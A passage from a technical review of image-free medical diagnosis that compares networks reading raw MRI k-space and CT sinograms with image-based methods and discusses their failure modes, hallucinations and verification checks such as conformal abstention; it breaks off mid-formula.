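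In CT, Lee and colleagues computed their sinograms with parallel beams, although a real scanner's beams spread out in a fan or cone. They added no photon noise, and they set negative attenuation values to zero because these could only be noise. Their estimates of dose savings are therefore untested, and they call for tests on real low-dose data. He and colleagues used recorded chest scans and had to deal with complications that the simulation avoided, because the detector's starting angle and height and the direction of the scan, head to foot or foot to head, varied between patients.

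### Hidden processing in public images

Finished images have often been processed in ways their later users don't know about. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this can distort research on image reconstruction. The study applied common processing steps in controlled amounts to recorded fastMRI data, then trained and tested three reconstruction methods on each version.

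The first step was zero-padding. Many scanners surround the recorded k-space with zeros before the inverse transform, which makes the pixels smaller and more numerous but adds no detail. If someone transforms the image back after coil combination, small artificial values replace the zeros, so the k-space looks complete even though only its middle comes from real measurements.

Most undersampling patterns sample the centre of k-space more densely, so with padded data they keep a larger share of the true measurements than the nominal rate. Shimron and colleagues tested patterns that kept 17% of k-space, a nominal acceleration of 6. After twofold padding, a pattern with slightly denser sampling at the centre kept 24% of the true measurements, a real acceleration of 4.1, and one with much denser sampling there kept 38%, a real acceleration of 2.6.

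The second step was JPEG compression, which simplifies an image to save space, and a simpler image is easier to reconstruct. The error measure doesn't reveal the damage because the reference image was compressed the same way. The table shows how much each step reduced the measured error.

| Reconstruction method | Twofold zero-padding | Heavy JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 26% to 34% | 39% to 67% |
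| Dictionary learning, which builds images from learned patches | 37% to 42% | 15% to 36% |
| Neural network | 38% to 41% | 36% to 44% |

None of these improvements is real. When the group applied networks trained on padded data to unpadded data, performance dropped by up to 47%, and fine details around the meniscus became blurred or barely visible.

Shimron and colleagues tested only reconstruction and averaged their results over 122 knee slices from seven people, so their percentages can't be applied to diagnosis. Padding should still affect diagnosis, because a classifier also benefits from receiving more true data than its nominal acceleration implies. It would distort comparisons between two networks given the same data less than it would distort claims about how much a scan can be shortened. Researchers can check for padding by looking at the edges of k-space, and can crop it off.

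Parallel imaging, which uses the differences between coils to fill in skipped lines, causes a similar problem. Zbontar and colleagues note that most of fastMRI's stored images come from accelerated scans completed this way. K-space computed from such an image includes lines that the scanner never recorded. In *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025) treat this as another source of hidden bias and derive an upper limit on the reconstruction error for a given sampling pattern.

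### When simulated training works

Simulated data can be good enough for training if researchers model the scanner carefully. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a reconstruction network on 1.1 million examples made from ordinary photographs. They used two colour channels of each photograph as the real and imaginary parts of an image. They then adjusted the phase to span the full 360 degrees, simulated a new set of coils for every example and added noise over a wide range of strengths.

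They tested this network on recorded k-space from scanners with fields of 0.3 to 7 tesla. It outperformed every competing method on all eight benchmarks that differed from the brain scans the competitors had trained on. The best competitor had trained on recorded scans from a single hospital's brain protocol, and its images were up to 10 decibels worse on other data. Training on recorded scans therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will work on different kinds of data.

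Image-free diagnosis can use only part of this approach. A network can learn reconstruction from photographs because the physics is the same for a street scene as for a brain, but learning what a tumour looks like in k-space requires data from patients with known diagnoses. Unlike most image-free studies, Shang and colleagues also tested on recorded data, although they too removed k-space lines after the scan.

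### Recorded and simulated data from the same breasts

Rotkopf and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of recorded and simulated k-space. Their task was to outline breast lesions in MRI scans taken before and after an injection of contrast agent, which brightens tumours. Subtracting the earlier scan from the later one makes the lesions stand out. The group used three sets of data:

- **Recorded:** k-space from the fastMRI breast collection, which covers 284 women scanned at one institution. The scores come from 63 examinations with confirmed cancer.
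- **Simulated from the same scans:** k-space computed from the reconstructed images of that collection.
- **Simulated from other scans:** k-space computed from the magnitude images of 1,506 patients in MAMA-MIA, a collection from several centres.

They compared four designs based on a three-dimensional U-Net. Two were image networks, one of which used magnitude images and the other complex images, which include phase. The third worked entirely in k-space, and only its finished outline went through an inverse Fourier transform. The fourth, the hybrid, had a trainable k-space stage that learned to filter and sharpen the data, a fixed inverse Fourier transform, and a trainable image stage that found the lesion. The table gives the mean Dice scores.

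| Data | Acceleration | Magnitude images | Complex images | k-space only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Recorded | 4 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Recorded | 16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Simulated, same scans | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Simulated, same scans | 4 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Simulated, same scans | 16 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
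| Simulated, MAMA-MIA | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Simulated, MAMA-MIA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Simulated, MAMA-MIA | 16 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The first six rows allow an estimate of how much simulation favours the hybrid. With complete recorded data, the hybrid scored 0.01 below the magnitude network, but with simulated data from the same scans it scored 0.05 above. Replacing recorded data with simulated data also increased its lead from 0.01 to 0.06 at fourfold acceleration and from 0.16 to 0.23 at 16-fold. Simulation therefore added 0.05 to 0.07 to the hybrid's advantage, more than many of the differences between raw-data and image networks in other studies. The estimate is rough because it rests on 63 examinations and the reconstruction behind the simulated version may have removed noise.

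The hybrid's advantage at high acceleration also appears in the recorded data, so simulation alone doesn't explain it. The magnitude network missed the lesion completely in 73% of examinations at 16-fold acceleration and in all of them at 32-fold, where the hybrid still marked part of the lesion in about a quarter. The hybrid also did better when noise was added to complete k-space. When the noise had ten times the power of the signal, the hybrid scored 0.41 and the magnitude network 0.11.

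Extra information can't explain this advantage over image networks, because the complex-image network received the same data as the hybrid, after a reversible transform, and did worse than even the magnitude network on recorded scans. The hybrid must have used the data better, helped by about nine times as much computation. As in the glioma study, the image networks also received uncorrected images. All four designs had trained with accelerations of at most 4, so their training hadn't included 16-fold aliasing.

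Even the recorded data in this study had been processed. The scanner sampled k-space along spokes, and the group converted these to a regular grid before merging the coils and removing lines. A real scan 16 times shorter would have different gaps and artefacts. The scores also cover only women with cancer, so they don't measure how often the hybrid would mark a lesion in a healthy breast.

### Where the labels come from

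Even with perfect raw data, a test can't show that a network detects more than radiologists do if their readings are used as the correct answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill and the radiologists recognise 90 of them from the images. A network that copies the radiologists gets a perfect score. A network that correctly identifies all 100 ranks below it, because the ten cases the radiologists missed count as false alarms and reduce its specificity to 900/910, or 98.9%.

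This limit applies to Lee and colleagues and to the knee studies. It applies only in part to Rotkopf and colleagues, because the cancers were confirmed but a radiologist drew the outlines used to calculate the Dice scores. k-MTR's disease labels depend less on the images, but its k-space is simulated, so it can't add information to the images.

To show that raw data contain information the image lacks, a study needs data recorded on a real scanner and a diagnosis that doesn't depend on reading the image. He and colleagues had both, but radiologists had already found all the lesions on the images, so the study couldn't test whether raw data reveal disease that the image doesn't show.

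Biopsies alone can't answer that question, since doctors rarely take tissue from someone whose scan looks normal. Researchers would have to save the raw data of a large group, follow everyone for months or years, and check whether the network's extra alarms predicted later disease.

### The quality of the evidence

He and colleagues call their study prospective because they recruited patients for it from November 2019 to May 2021. Neither it nor any study in the table below was a trial of image-free care, in which doctors act on the network's answer and researchers record what happens to the patients. The knee, breast and heart studies also removed k-space lines from complete data, so their patients never had a shortened scan.

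The last column shows whether the researchers tested the network at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Such a test can reveal whether a network depends on one hospital's scanners or patients.

| Study | Raw data | Source of labels | Test patients | Outside hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, haemorrhage | Simulated | Five neuroradiologists reading images | 121 scans | No |
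| He and colleagues, lung cancer | Recorded | Tissue diagnosis | 55 | No |
| Du and colleagues, torn meniscus | Recorded | One radiologist reading images | Counted by slice | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, heart disease | Simulated, with invented phase | Health records | 1,000 | No |
| González-Cebrián and colleagues, multiple sclerosis | Simulated, including the lesions | Known from the simulation | 2 digital brains | No |
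| Rotkopf and colleagues, fastMRI breast | Recorded, then regridded | Confirmed cancer, outlined by a radiologist | 63 examinations | No |
| Rotkopf and colleagues, MAMA-MIA | Simulated | Specialists' outlines on images | 1,506 | Several centres, none kept for testing |

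## How diagnosis without an image goes wrong

None of the image-free studies in the last table tested its network at a hospital that had supplied no training data, so they show little about how the networks perform when the scanner, patient or disease is unlike those in the training data. Networks that reconstruct images from undersampled data have a longer record of known failures. They are the networks most similar to image-free ones, because they start from the same measurements and rely on their training to make up for missing data.

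The table lists the main ways an image-free system can fail. The last column separates what researchers have measured on such systems from what is only an inference.

| Cause of failure | What a reader might see on an image | Evidence for image-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner, coil or protocol | Unusual brightness, contrast or blur | Inferred from reconstruction networks |
| Sparser sampling than in training | Overlapping copies of the anatomy | Measured on recorded k-space |
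| Patient movement | Ghosts, streaks or blur | Effect on diagnosis inferred |
| Metal | A dark gap with distorted surroundings | Measured only with simulated signal loss |
| Faulty coil or stray signal | A dark area or stripes | Inferred from the physics |
| Shortcut | Often nothing | Inferred from image networks |
| Lesion too small for the recorded samples | Blur, or nothing if a network has filled the gap | Measured, mostly in simulations |
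| Disease outside the closed question | The disease itself | Follows from the fixed set of answers |

### Unfamiliar scanners and sampling

*Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, says that sources of MRI data differ in hardware, manufacturers' scan settings, patient populations and body regions, among other things. It reports that many models entered in the 2019 fastMRI challenge, a reconstruction contest, were sensitive to such differences.

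Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Auditing Residual Drifting for Pathology-Preserving Accelerated Knee MRI*, measured the loss for several networks trained on fastMRI knee scans from Siemens scanners. They tested the networks on Stanford knee scans from GE scanners, which used a different pulse sequence. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between each network's images and images from complete data, where 1 means identical. All scans had an acceleration factor of 4.

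| Network | fastMRI knees | Stanford knees | Stanford knees after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoDL | 0.861 | 0.701 | 0.884 |
| SENSE-VarNet | 0.862 | 0.693 | 0.826 |
| Lyu and colleagues' network | 0.866 | 0.724 | 0.826 |

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, found that classical methods and neural networks lost similar amounts of accuracy when they moved from fastMRI knees to a Stanford collection. Classical methods have this weakness too because researchers tune their settings on a particular collection. Retraining on 119 Stanford scans recovered most or all of the loss, so the main problem was unfamiliarity rather than the Stanford knees being harder to reconstruct.

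Some of these errors do little harm when a person looks at the image. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023), networks trained on knee scans from 15 coils reconstructed brain scans from four coils. They misjudged the overall brightness, which lowered their SSIM, but the pictures looked almost the same. Radiologists also routinely adjust brightness themselves. An automatic measurement has no such correction unless someone builds it in. If the proposed handheld device for hydrocephalus calculated the amount of fluid directly from signal strength, a signal 20% too strong would make the estimate 20% too high.

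Reconstruction also corrects for differences in how a scan was made. If a CT scanner's X-ray tube starts a quarter-turn later, the columns of the sinogram shift even though the patient is the same. Reconstruction software uses the tube's recorded position, so the picture stays upright. A network that reads the sinogram needs either the same correction or training on many starting positions.

Collecting more scan data can make a reconstructed image worse. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested five reconstruction networks that accept different amounts of data. When they supplied more samples than the networks had trained on, three networks produced worse images, one stopped improving, and one improved as expected. A hospital that slowed down its scans to collect more data could therefore get worse images.

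The image-free k-space networks of Rotkopf and colleagues were trained at accelerations of up to 4, and their accuracy fell steeply at 16, where the scan collects far less data. A network that misses a lesion may leave the outline empty, which is also the correct output for a healthy breast. A doctor who saw only the outline couldn't tell the two cases apart, but a simple image reconstruction from so little data would show obvious aliasing.

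### Movement, stray signals and metal

A fault confined to one place in the image affects every k-space sample, so it can be harder to find in the raw data. Faults confined to a few k-space samples can be easier to find there, because in the image they are spread across the whole picture.

Patient movement should be easier to find in raw data than in the image. *SISMIK for brain MRI* (2023) corrects head movement in k-space by using the disturbance's precise location there. The lines recorded before and after a movement don't match. In the image, the same movement causes damage everywhere. According to Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, it appears as ghosts if the scanner records k-space in parallel lines, and as streaks or blur if it records along spokes. A radiologist who recognises these patterns can ask for another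 scan.

The GE study by Ravishankar and colleagues found no such advantage, and its raw-data network was slightly worse than the image network at detecting head movement. But the group had computed the k-space from finished magnitude images, resized to 128 × 128 pixels. The original lines were no longer separate in these data, so the test couldn't show whether recorded k-space makes movement easier to detect. The study also didn't measure how often undetected movement leads to a wrong diagnosis.

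Stray electrical noise can also be confined to a small part of k-space. Suppose it adds 2 to the second sample of the healthy four-pixel line, which gives 40, 2, 0, 0. The disease that changes the pixels to 11, 10, 9, 10 gives 40, 2, 0, 2. Only the fourth sample differs, so the shortest scan for this disease, which records just the second, can't distinguish the noise from the disease. In a full-size image, the noise would put stripes across the whole slice, which a lesion doesn't do.

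A faulty receiver coil darkens the part of the image nearest to it. In the raw data, that coil's readings are weak or missing, which is easy to notice if each coil's data stay separate. If software merges the coils' data before they reach the network, as it did for Rotkopf and colleagues' networks, that clue is lost.

Metal in the body disturbs the magnetic field around it, which causes a local fault in an MRI image. Ravishankar and colleagues claim that raw-data networks are more resilient to such faults. They base this on the test described earlier, in which the raw-data network outlined the hippocampus in about 55% of altered scans and the image network in 13%.

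The test was much easier than one with real metal would have been. The group changed the brightness inside the hippocampus by 5% to 50% and then computed k-space from the altered picture. Real metal also disturbs the phase, moves some of the signal to the wrong place, and can remove the signal altogether. Even so, the raw-data network failed when the signal dropped by more than 30%. The image network had trouble with a drop of only 10%, which suggests it was unusually sensitive to brightness. Training it on images of varied brightness might have narrowed the gap between the two networks.

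The choice of task is also a problem. The raw-data network may have relied on where the hippocampus usually lies, which counts as resilience in this test but could be dangerous in diagnosis. If metal hides a bleed, a network that assumes normal anatomy there gives a false all-clear. A radiologist would see the dark gap and could report that this part of the brain could not be assessed.

In CT, a piece of metal causes streaks across the image but appears as a single bright curve in the sinogram. The metal might therefore be easier for a network to filter out from the sinogram, although beams that pass through it still carry little information about the tissue behind it.

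### Shortcuts from the patient and the scanner

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the disease. Suppose a hospital sends its sicker patients to scanner A, so that 80 of 100 patients on scanner A have cancer, compared with 20 of 100 on scanner B. A network that recognises only the scanner and labels everyone on A as ill is right for 160 of the 200 patients, and its AUC is 0.8. At a hospital that assigns patients to scanners at random, it would do no better than chance. He and colleagues' raw-data network reached about the same AUC for lung cancer. Nothing suggests that their network used a shortcut, but an AUC alone can't rule one out.

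Raw MRI data contain many clues to the scanner, including the number of coils, each coil's sensitivity pattern, the correlations in the noise and the order in which the scanner samples k-space. Rotkopf and colleagues point out that k-space retains information about reception, coils and sampling that reconstruction partly removes. They present this as a possible advantage for finding lesions, but the same information could identify the machine. In CT, the detector layout and the tube's starting position are similar clues.

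Finished images have their own traces of processing, such as zero-padding and the manufacturer's filters. They can also contain unsuspected information about the patient. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that networks could identify patients' race from images when experts could not. A network could use race as a shortcut to a diagnosis if the disease was more common in one racial group of the training patients. Because the Fourier transform is reversible, complete k-space contains any clue that a network finds in the corresponding image.

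An image therefore gives only partial protection against shortcuts. It helps when the shortcut is visible, such as a surgical drain that mostly appears in patients already receiving treatment, because a doctor who looks at the image can see that the network marked the drain. Looking doesn't help when the clue is invisible, as in the study by Gichoya and colleagues, and raw data add more clues of this kind. The studies described here don't show how often image-free networks use them, because those that compared raw data with images measured accuracy without testing what produced it.

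### Small lesions and missing samples

The lesion in the four-pixel line covers a single pixel and changes every k-space sample equally, by 2. A scan that records one sample in eight would therefore capture only an eighth of the signal energy from such a lesion. Smooth lesions, such as the artificial tumours of Xiao and colleagues, lose much less because their signal is concentrated near the centre of k-space, which accelerated scans usually keep.

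*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) argues that no method can guarantee the recovery of a detail that leaves no distinguishable trace in the measurements. The researchers took abnormalities that radiologists had marked in fastMRI scans, added them to other images and simulated an accelerated scan, which collects fewer samples. In the examples they give, a U-Net treated the abnormality as noise and reconstructed almost the same image with it as without it.

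In a review of 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction, Mai and colleagues describe a clinical comparison of a two-minute protocol with a ten-minute one. Two neuroradiologists examined 66 pairs of scans and agreed on the main diagnosis in 65. In the remaining pair, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, 5 millimetres against 4, so the missing samples may not have been the cause. One case can't show how often this happens, but an overall rating of image quality had found no difference between the protocols.

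Whether a radiologist can tell that a lesion may have been lost depends on the reconstruction method. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) explains that methods with hand-written assumptions about images tend to fail visibly, for example by smoothing away fine structures. A radiologist who sees the blur knows that small lesions could be missing. A neural network can produce a sharp image with the lesion gone, which gives the radiologist no more warning than having no image at all.

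An image-free classifier can give a low score even when the scan data contain no usable evidence. Suppose it trained on slices of which 11.1% showed a torn meniscus, as in Du and colleagues' test set, and a new patient's samples don't indicate whether the meniscus is torn. If its scores are accurate probabilities, it should output 0.111, the proportion of training slices with a tear. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, this patient would get the same all-clear as one whose scan showed an intact meniscus.

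### Diseases outside the closed question

A classifier with a fixed set of answers always outputs one of them, whatever the input. A network trained only to detect haemorrhage can't report a brain tumour. It may correctly label the scan free of haemorrhage, or it may mistake the tumour for blood. In the first case, someone who reads the answer as an all-clear sends a seriously ill patient home.

This follows from how the classifier works, so no amount of extra haemorrhage data would solve it. Developers can add a catch-all category, but the network still learns it from particular examples. For ASMR, the adaptive sampling method of Yen and colleagues, "other brain abnormality" was the hardest of the eight tasks.

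A reconstruction network can show a radiologist details that it has no labels for and that never appeared in its training data, although it doesn't always do so. Antun and colleagues tested this by adding card symbols and letters to medical images. A network trained on heart scans reproduced them clearly, but one trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them.

### False detail in reconstructed images

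The strongest safety argument for skipping reconstruction is that a reconstructed image can itself be wrong. Antun and colleagues looked for tiny changes in the input that would most damage a network's output. In several networks, changes almost invisible to the eye created false structures or washed out real ones, while the images from classical methods barely changed. Some of the false structures looked plausible enough for a doctor to accept. One of the unstable networks was AUTOMAP, the design that Ravishankar and colleagues adapted for their raw-data networks. It is not known whether the adapted version is equally unstable.

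Later studies challenged the comparison with classical methods. Antun and colleagues had designed their changes to harm the neural networks, then applied the same changes to the classical methods. Darestani and colleagues designed separate changes for each method, using ten knee images. Every method was vulnerable to the changes designed for it and much less affected by changes designed for another.

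Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, compared more than 25 networks with a classical method that is mathematically guaranteed to be stable. In every setting they tried, including fastMRI knee scans, at least some networks were as robust as the classical method. Adding random noise to the training data made an important difference. One network trained without it had an error that rose sharply once the worst-case noise reached about 15% of the signal, but the same design stayed stable when trained with it.

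A theoretical paper, *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022), partly reconciles these findings. It notes strong evidence that networks can't be both highly accurate and stable when there is very little noise, but shows that they can be robust when the noise is stronger. However, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) again found that tiny changes can make networks invent features, and concluded that ordinary noise could easily do the same. Experiments by Genzel and colleagues give some reason to doubt that conclusion, because random noise did far less damage than worst-case noise of the same strength.

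False detail also appears without anyone searching for it. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) notes that some entries in the 2020 fastMRI challenge added brain structures that weren't there. Older software can do this too. Mai and colleagues cite a conventional filter that created false spots resembling tiny haemorrhages in a type of MRI used to detect bleeding.

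Common quality scores are poor at catching such errors. Mai and colleagues calculate how much the PSNR of a whole brain scan changes when a reconstruction erases a lesion:

ΔPSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres takes up about 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if the squared error is 100 times larger inside the stroke than elsewhere, the quality score changes by only 0.03 decibels. Only 18 of the 263 studies in the review had both a quality score and human readers for the same data.

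A reconstructed image can also be wrong even when it agrees with the measurements. The diseased line 11, 10, 9, 10 has the same first and third samples as the healthy line. If a scanner records only those two, a reconstruction network can erase the disease and still fit the measurements exactly. Mai and colleagues explain that the more samples a scan skips, the more a network can add or remove details without affecting this fit.

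These results show that reconstruction can mislead a radiologist, but not how often it does so in hospitals. The review by Mai and colleagues explicitly doesn't estimate how often this happens, and the worst-case experiments can't measure it.

### What skipping reconstruction removes

Diagnosing without a reconstructed image removes the risk that such an image would mislead someone, or that reconstruction errors would carry over to an automatic classifier.

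Lyu and colleagues measured the second kind of error. They trained a classifier on complete knee scans, then gave it reconstructions from undersampled data and counted how often its answer changed. They compared seven learned methods with a simple inverse transform that fills in the missing data with zeros.

| Acceleration | Meniscus, zeros in gaps | Meniscus, learned methods | Cartilage, zeros in gaps | Cartilage, learned methods |
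|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1% | 5.1% to 11.2% | 12.2% | 9.2% to 12.2% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 7.1% to 12.2% | 15.3% | 9.2% to 15.3% |
| 12 | 9.2% | 10.2% to 15.3% | 19.4% | 10.2% to 15.3% |

A picture that looks better doesn't necessarily preserve the diagnosis better. For the meniscus, the rough pictures looked much worse but changed fewer answers than most of the learned methods did. For cartilage, learned reconstruction usually helped. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 98 scans, so many of these differences amount to only a few knees. A changed answer also isn't always wrong, because the classifier could have been mistaken about the complete scan.

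A network that diagnoses without an image still has to infer missing data. k-MTR, for example, has to infer what the skipped k-space lines would have contributed. If it infers something false, the error stays in a list of 128 numbers and affects the diagnosis. Learned reconstruction can also add false detail, but that detail appears in a picture that a radiologist could compare with other images of the same patient.

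The classification step also has its own weakness. Between yes and no there must be a point where a tiny change in the measurements flips the answer, whereas a stable reconstruction would change only slightly. Antun and colleagues and Genzel and colleagues disagree about reconstruction, but both make this distinction.

Genzel and colleagues tested the distinction with handwritten digits. They reduced each 784-pixel digit to 300 measurements, each a random mixture of all the pixels, and used a network to identify the digit. The system reconstructed the digit internally, by either a classical or a learned method, before classifying it. With small amounts of worst-case noise, almost every answer was right. With more noise, accuracy fell to zero with both methods. In the example they show, the network gave the wrong answer even though the reconstructed picture was still recognisable as a 9.

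The experiment used digits, which are far simpler than scans, and noise designed to fool a classifier, which a hospital scanner doesn't produce. It still helps distinguish reconstruction errors from classification errors, which are easy to confuse. Here only the classifier failed, so someone looking at the reconstructed image could have corrected the answer. An image-free system would have given that person only the wrong digit.

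## Ways to check a diagnosis that comes without an image

A doctor who receives only a diagnosis can't check it by looking at an image, but a hospital has other ways to find errors. Some checks test the diagnosis for one patient, while others test the system and reveal a fault only after it has diagnosed many patients.

| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
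| Ordinary image as well | More scan time or radiation | Visible disease and artefacts | Disease that the image doesn't show |
| Picture decoded from the network | A decoder trained on complete images | Features that lack the anatomy | A diagnosis that ignores the anatomy |
| Map of influential samples | Access to the network's calculations | Reliance on the wrong part of the body | Clues that have no location |
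| Abstention | Recent cases with known diagnoses | Doubtful answers | Confident errors on unfamiliar patients |
| Alarm for unfamiliar input | A record of normal raw data | New hardware, movement, metal | Disease that leaves the samples looking normal |
| Phantom scans | An object with known contents | Scanner drift, faulty coils | Faults that occur only with patients |
| Full scan after an alarm | Capacity on an ordinary scanner | False alarms | Missed disease |
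| Follow-up and random audit | Time, and full scans of cleared patients | Missed disease | Rare misses, unless the audit is large |

### Making an ordinary image as well

The most direct check is to record enough data for a readable image. This adds negligible computing time, since *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making* reports a reconstruction time of 3.73 milliseconds, but it makes the scan longer. The paper estimates that the image-free knee scan takes 16 seconds and a complete scan takes 160, so scanning for an image would take 80 seconds at an acceleration factor of 2 and 40 seconds at a factor of 4.

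The check therefore uses up 64 or 24 of the 144 seconds that the image-free scan saves, provided that the lines recorded for the network also count towards the image. The faster image depends more on learned reconstruction, which can erase a small lesion. In CT, the check requires more radiation, because a sharp image needs more angles than a sparse sinogram provides. If the network reads complete raw data from an ordinary scan, the image adds almost no time or radiation, and the hospital has little reason not to keep it.

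A radiologist could read every image, but that would save no reading time. A second network could instead diagnose from the images, and a radiologist would read only those on which the two networks disagree. Suppose both networks have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and make their errors independently. They would disagree on 180 of 1,000 healthy people, and they would both miss 10 of 1,000 ill people, whose images would not reach a radiologist.

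Assuming that the two networks make independent errors is optimistic, because both work from the same measurements and a small lesion is hard for either to detect. If the image network also missed half of the cases that the raw-data network missed, both would wrongly clear 50 of the 1,000 ill people. A second network is most useful if it is designed differently and trained on different data.

### Decoding a picture from the network

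k-MTR's developers used a cheaper check that needs no extra scan data. Their decoder drew the heart from the encoder's features, the numbers that the encoder computes from a scan, almost as accurately as a dedicated reconstruction method. Zhang and colleagues call this a validation check of the anatomy that the features contain.

A faithful picture decoded from a network's features shows that they contain the anatomy, but not that the diagnosis depends on it. For example, a network might describe the four-pixel line by five numbers, 10, 10, 12, 10 and 1, where the last identifies the scanner. A decoder can draw the line perfectly, lesion included, from the first four numbers, even if the classifier has learned a shortcut and uses only the fifth.

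The k-MTR group adjusted the whole encoder when it trained for each task, with different settings for disease, measurements and outlines, so the picture and the diagnosis probably don't come from exactly the same encoder. The picture's quality score would also hardly change if the decoder left out a small lesion.

A better test would adjust the features until the lesion disappears from the decoded picture, then run the classifier again to see whether the diagnosis changes. In the five-number example, changing 12 to 10 removes the lesion from the picture but doesn't change the classifier's answer, which reveals the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

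A decoded picture can still help check a single patient's diagnosis. If it shows an obvious abnormality and the network has given an all-clear, someone should investigate. Software can also transform the picture back to k-space and compare it with the samples the scanner recorded. A large mismatch means the picture doesn't fit the patient, but this comparison can't check the samples the scanner skipped, which may be needed to show a small lesion.

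### Mapping what influenced the answer

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affected a network's output. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), which applied such maps to tumour classification, describes two kinds of method for making them. Perturbation methods change part of the input and record how the output changes. Backpropagation methods work backwards through the network. The simplest of these calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input value.

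That study used chemical spectra, where a marked value corresponds to a particular part of the spectrum. A marked k-space sample doesn't correspond to any single place in the body, so a doctor can use the map only after it is converted into the image plane.

The four-pixel line shows how this works. Suppose a network looks for a lesion at position 2 by calculating that pixel from the k-space samples S(0) to S(3):

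score = (S(0) − S(1) + S(2) − S(3)) / 4

The gradient is ¼, −¼, ¼, −¼, so all four samples matter equally. The Fourier transform of these weights is 0, 0, 1, 0, which correctly marks position 2. The software must keep the signs and phases of a k-space map, just as it must for the scan. If it keeps only the size of each weight, as it might for a simple heat map, it transforms ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ and gets 1, 0, 0, 0, which marks position 0, where there is no lesion.

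Undersampling also makes the map ambiguous. If the scanner records only the first and third samples and the network gives each a weight of ½, the converted map is 1, 0, 1, 0. It marks two positions half a line apart, just as the image would show two copies of the lesion. No conversion can produce a map for a scan made without gradients.

Back-projection converts weights on a sinogram into image space. In one illustration, Lee and colleagues did the reverse. They circled a haemorrhage on a CT image and used the Radon transform to highlight the band it occupies in the sinogram. The band shows where the evidence lies, but not whether SinoNet used it.

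A transformer's attention weights provide another kind of map, indicating which samples the network combines. *K-Space Transformer for Undersampled MRI Reconstruction* (2022) plots these weights and finds that some parts of the network draw on all of k-space while others concentrate on certain regions. That network makes images, so its maps don't explain a diagnosis. Even in a diagnostic network, attention weights could show that two samples were combined without showing that the network treated them as evidence of disease.

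Saliency maps have limits that a correct conversion doesn't remove. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can be close to zero even for strong evidence if the score is already near its maximum. A map centred on the right spot doesn't show that the network interpreted that spot correctly, since the network could have mistaken normal fluid for a lesion. Clues such as correlated noise between coils have no location, so the map may spread them across the whole picture. After a false all-clear, the map shows what the network used, so it may not mark the lesion the network missed.

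### Letting the system abstain

A system can also withhold a diagnosis when its confidence is low and refer the patient for a full scan. This requires a rule for when confidence is too low. A radiologist interviewed for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) wanted to know "Is it good enough or is it not?" rather than weigh 83% against 87%.

Conformal prediction provides such a rule for any network that gives probabilities. For a closed question, it works as follows:

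1. Collect n cases with known diagnoses that the network hasn't trained on.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the network gave to the correct answer from 1. A high result means a poor prediction.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the results from lowest to highest. The threshold is the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, calculate the same figure for every possible answer, and keep the answers at or below the threshold.

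With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th result. If the threshold is 0.7, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

| Probability of disease | Answers kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Healthy | The system clears the patient |
| 0.4 | Healthy and diseased | The system abstains |
| 0.9 | Diseased | The system raises an alarm |

If the threshold is below 0.5, some patients keep neither answer, and the system should abstain for them too.

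Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024) explain in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* that the method keeps the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, however poor the network is. A poor network abstains more often. The guarantee holds if the new patient and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival was equally likely. In practice, the new patient has to come from a population with the same mix of diseases as the calibration cases, and be scanned with the same kind of scanner and protocol.

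Even a change in how experts label scans can break this assumption. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) found that predictions became unreliable when the standard of agreement among experts differed between the training and test data, and concluded that any off-the-shelf model needs calibration before use.

### When the guarantee leaves out the sick

The guarantee is an average over all patients, which is dangerous when disease is rare. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a system that clears everyone is right for 99.5% of people and misses every case. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give the least that the guarantee promises to diseased patients. If π is the prevalence, the share of diseased patients for whom the system keeps the answer "diseased" is at least

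1 − α/π

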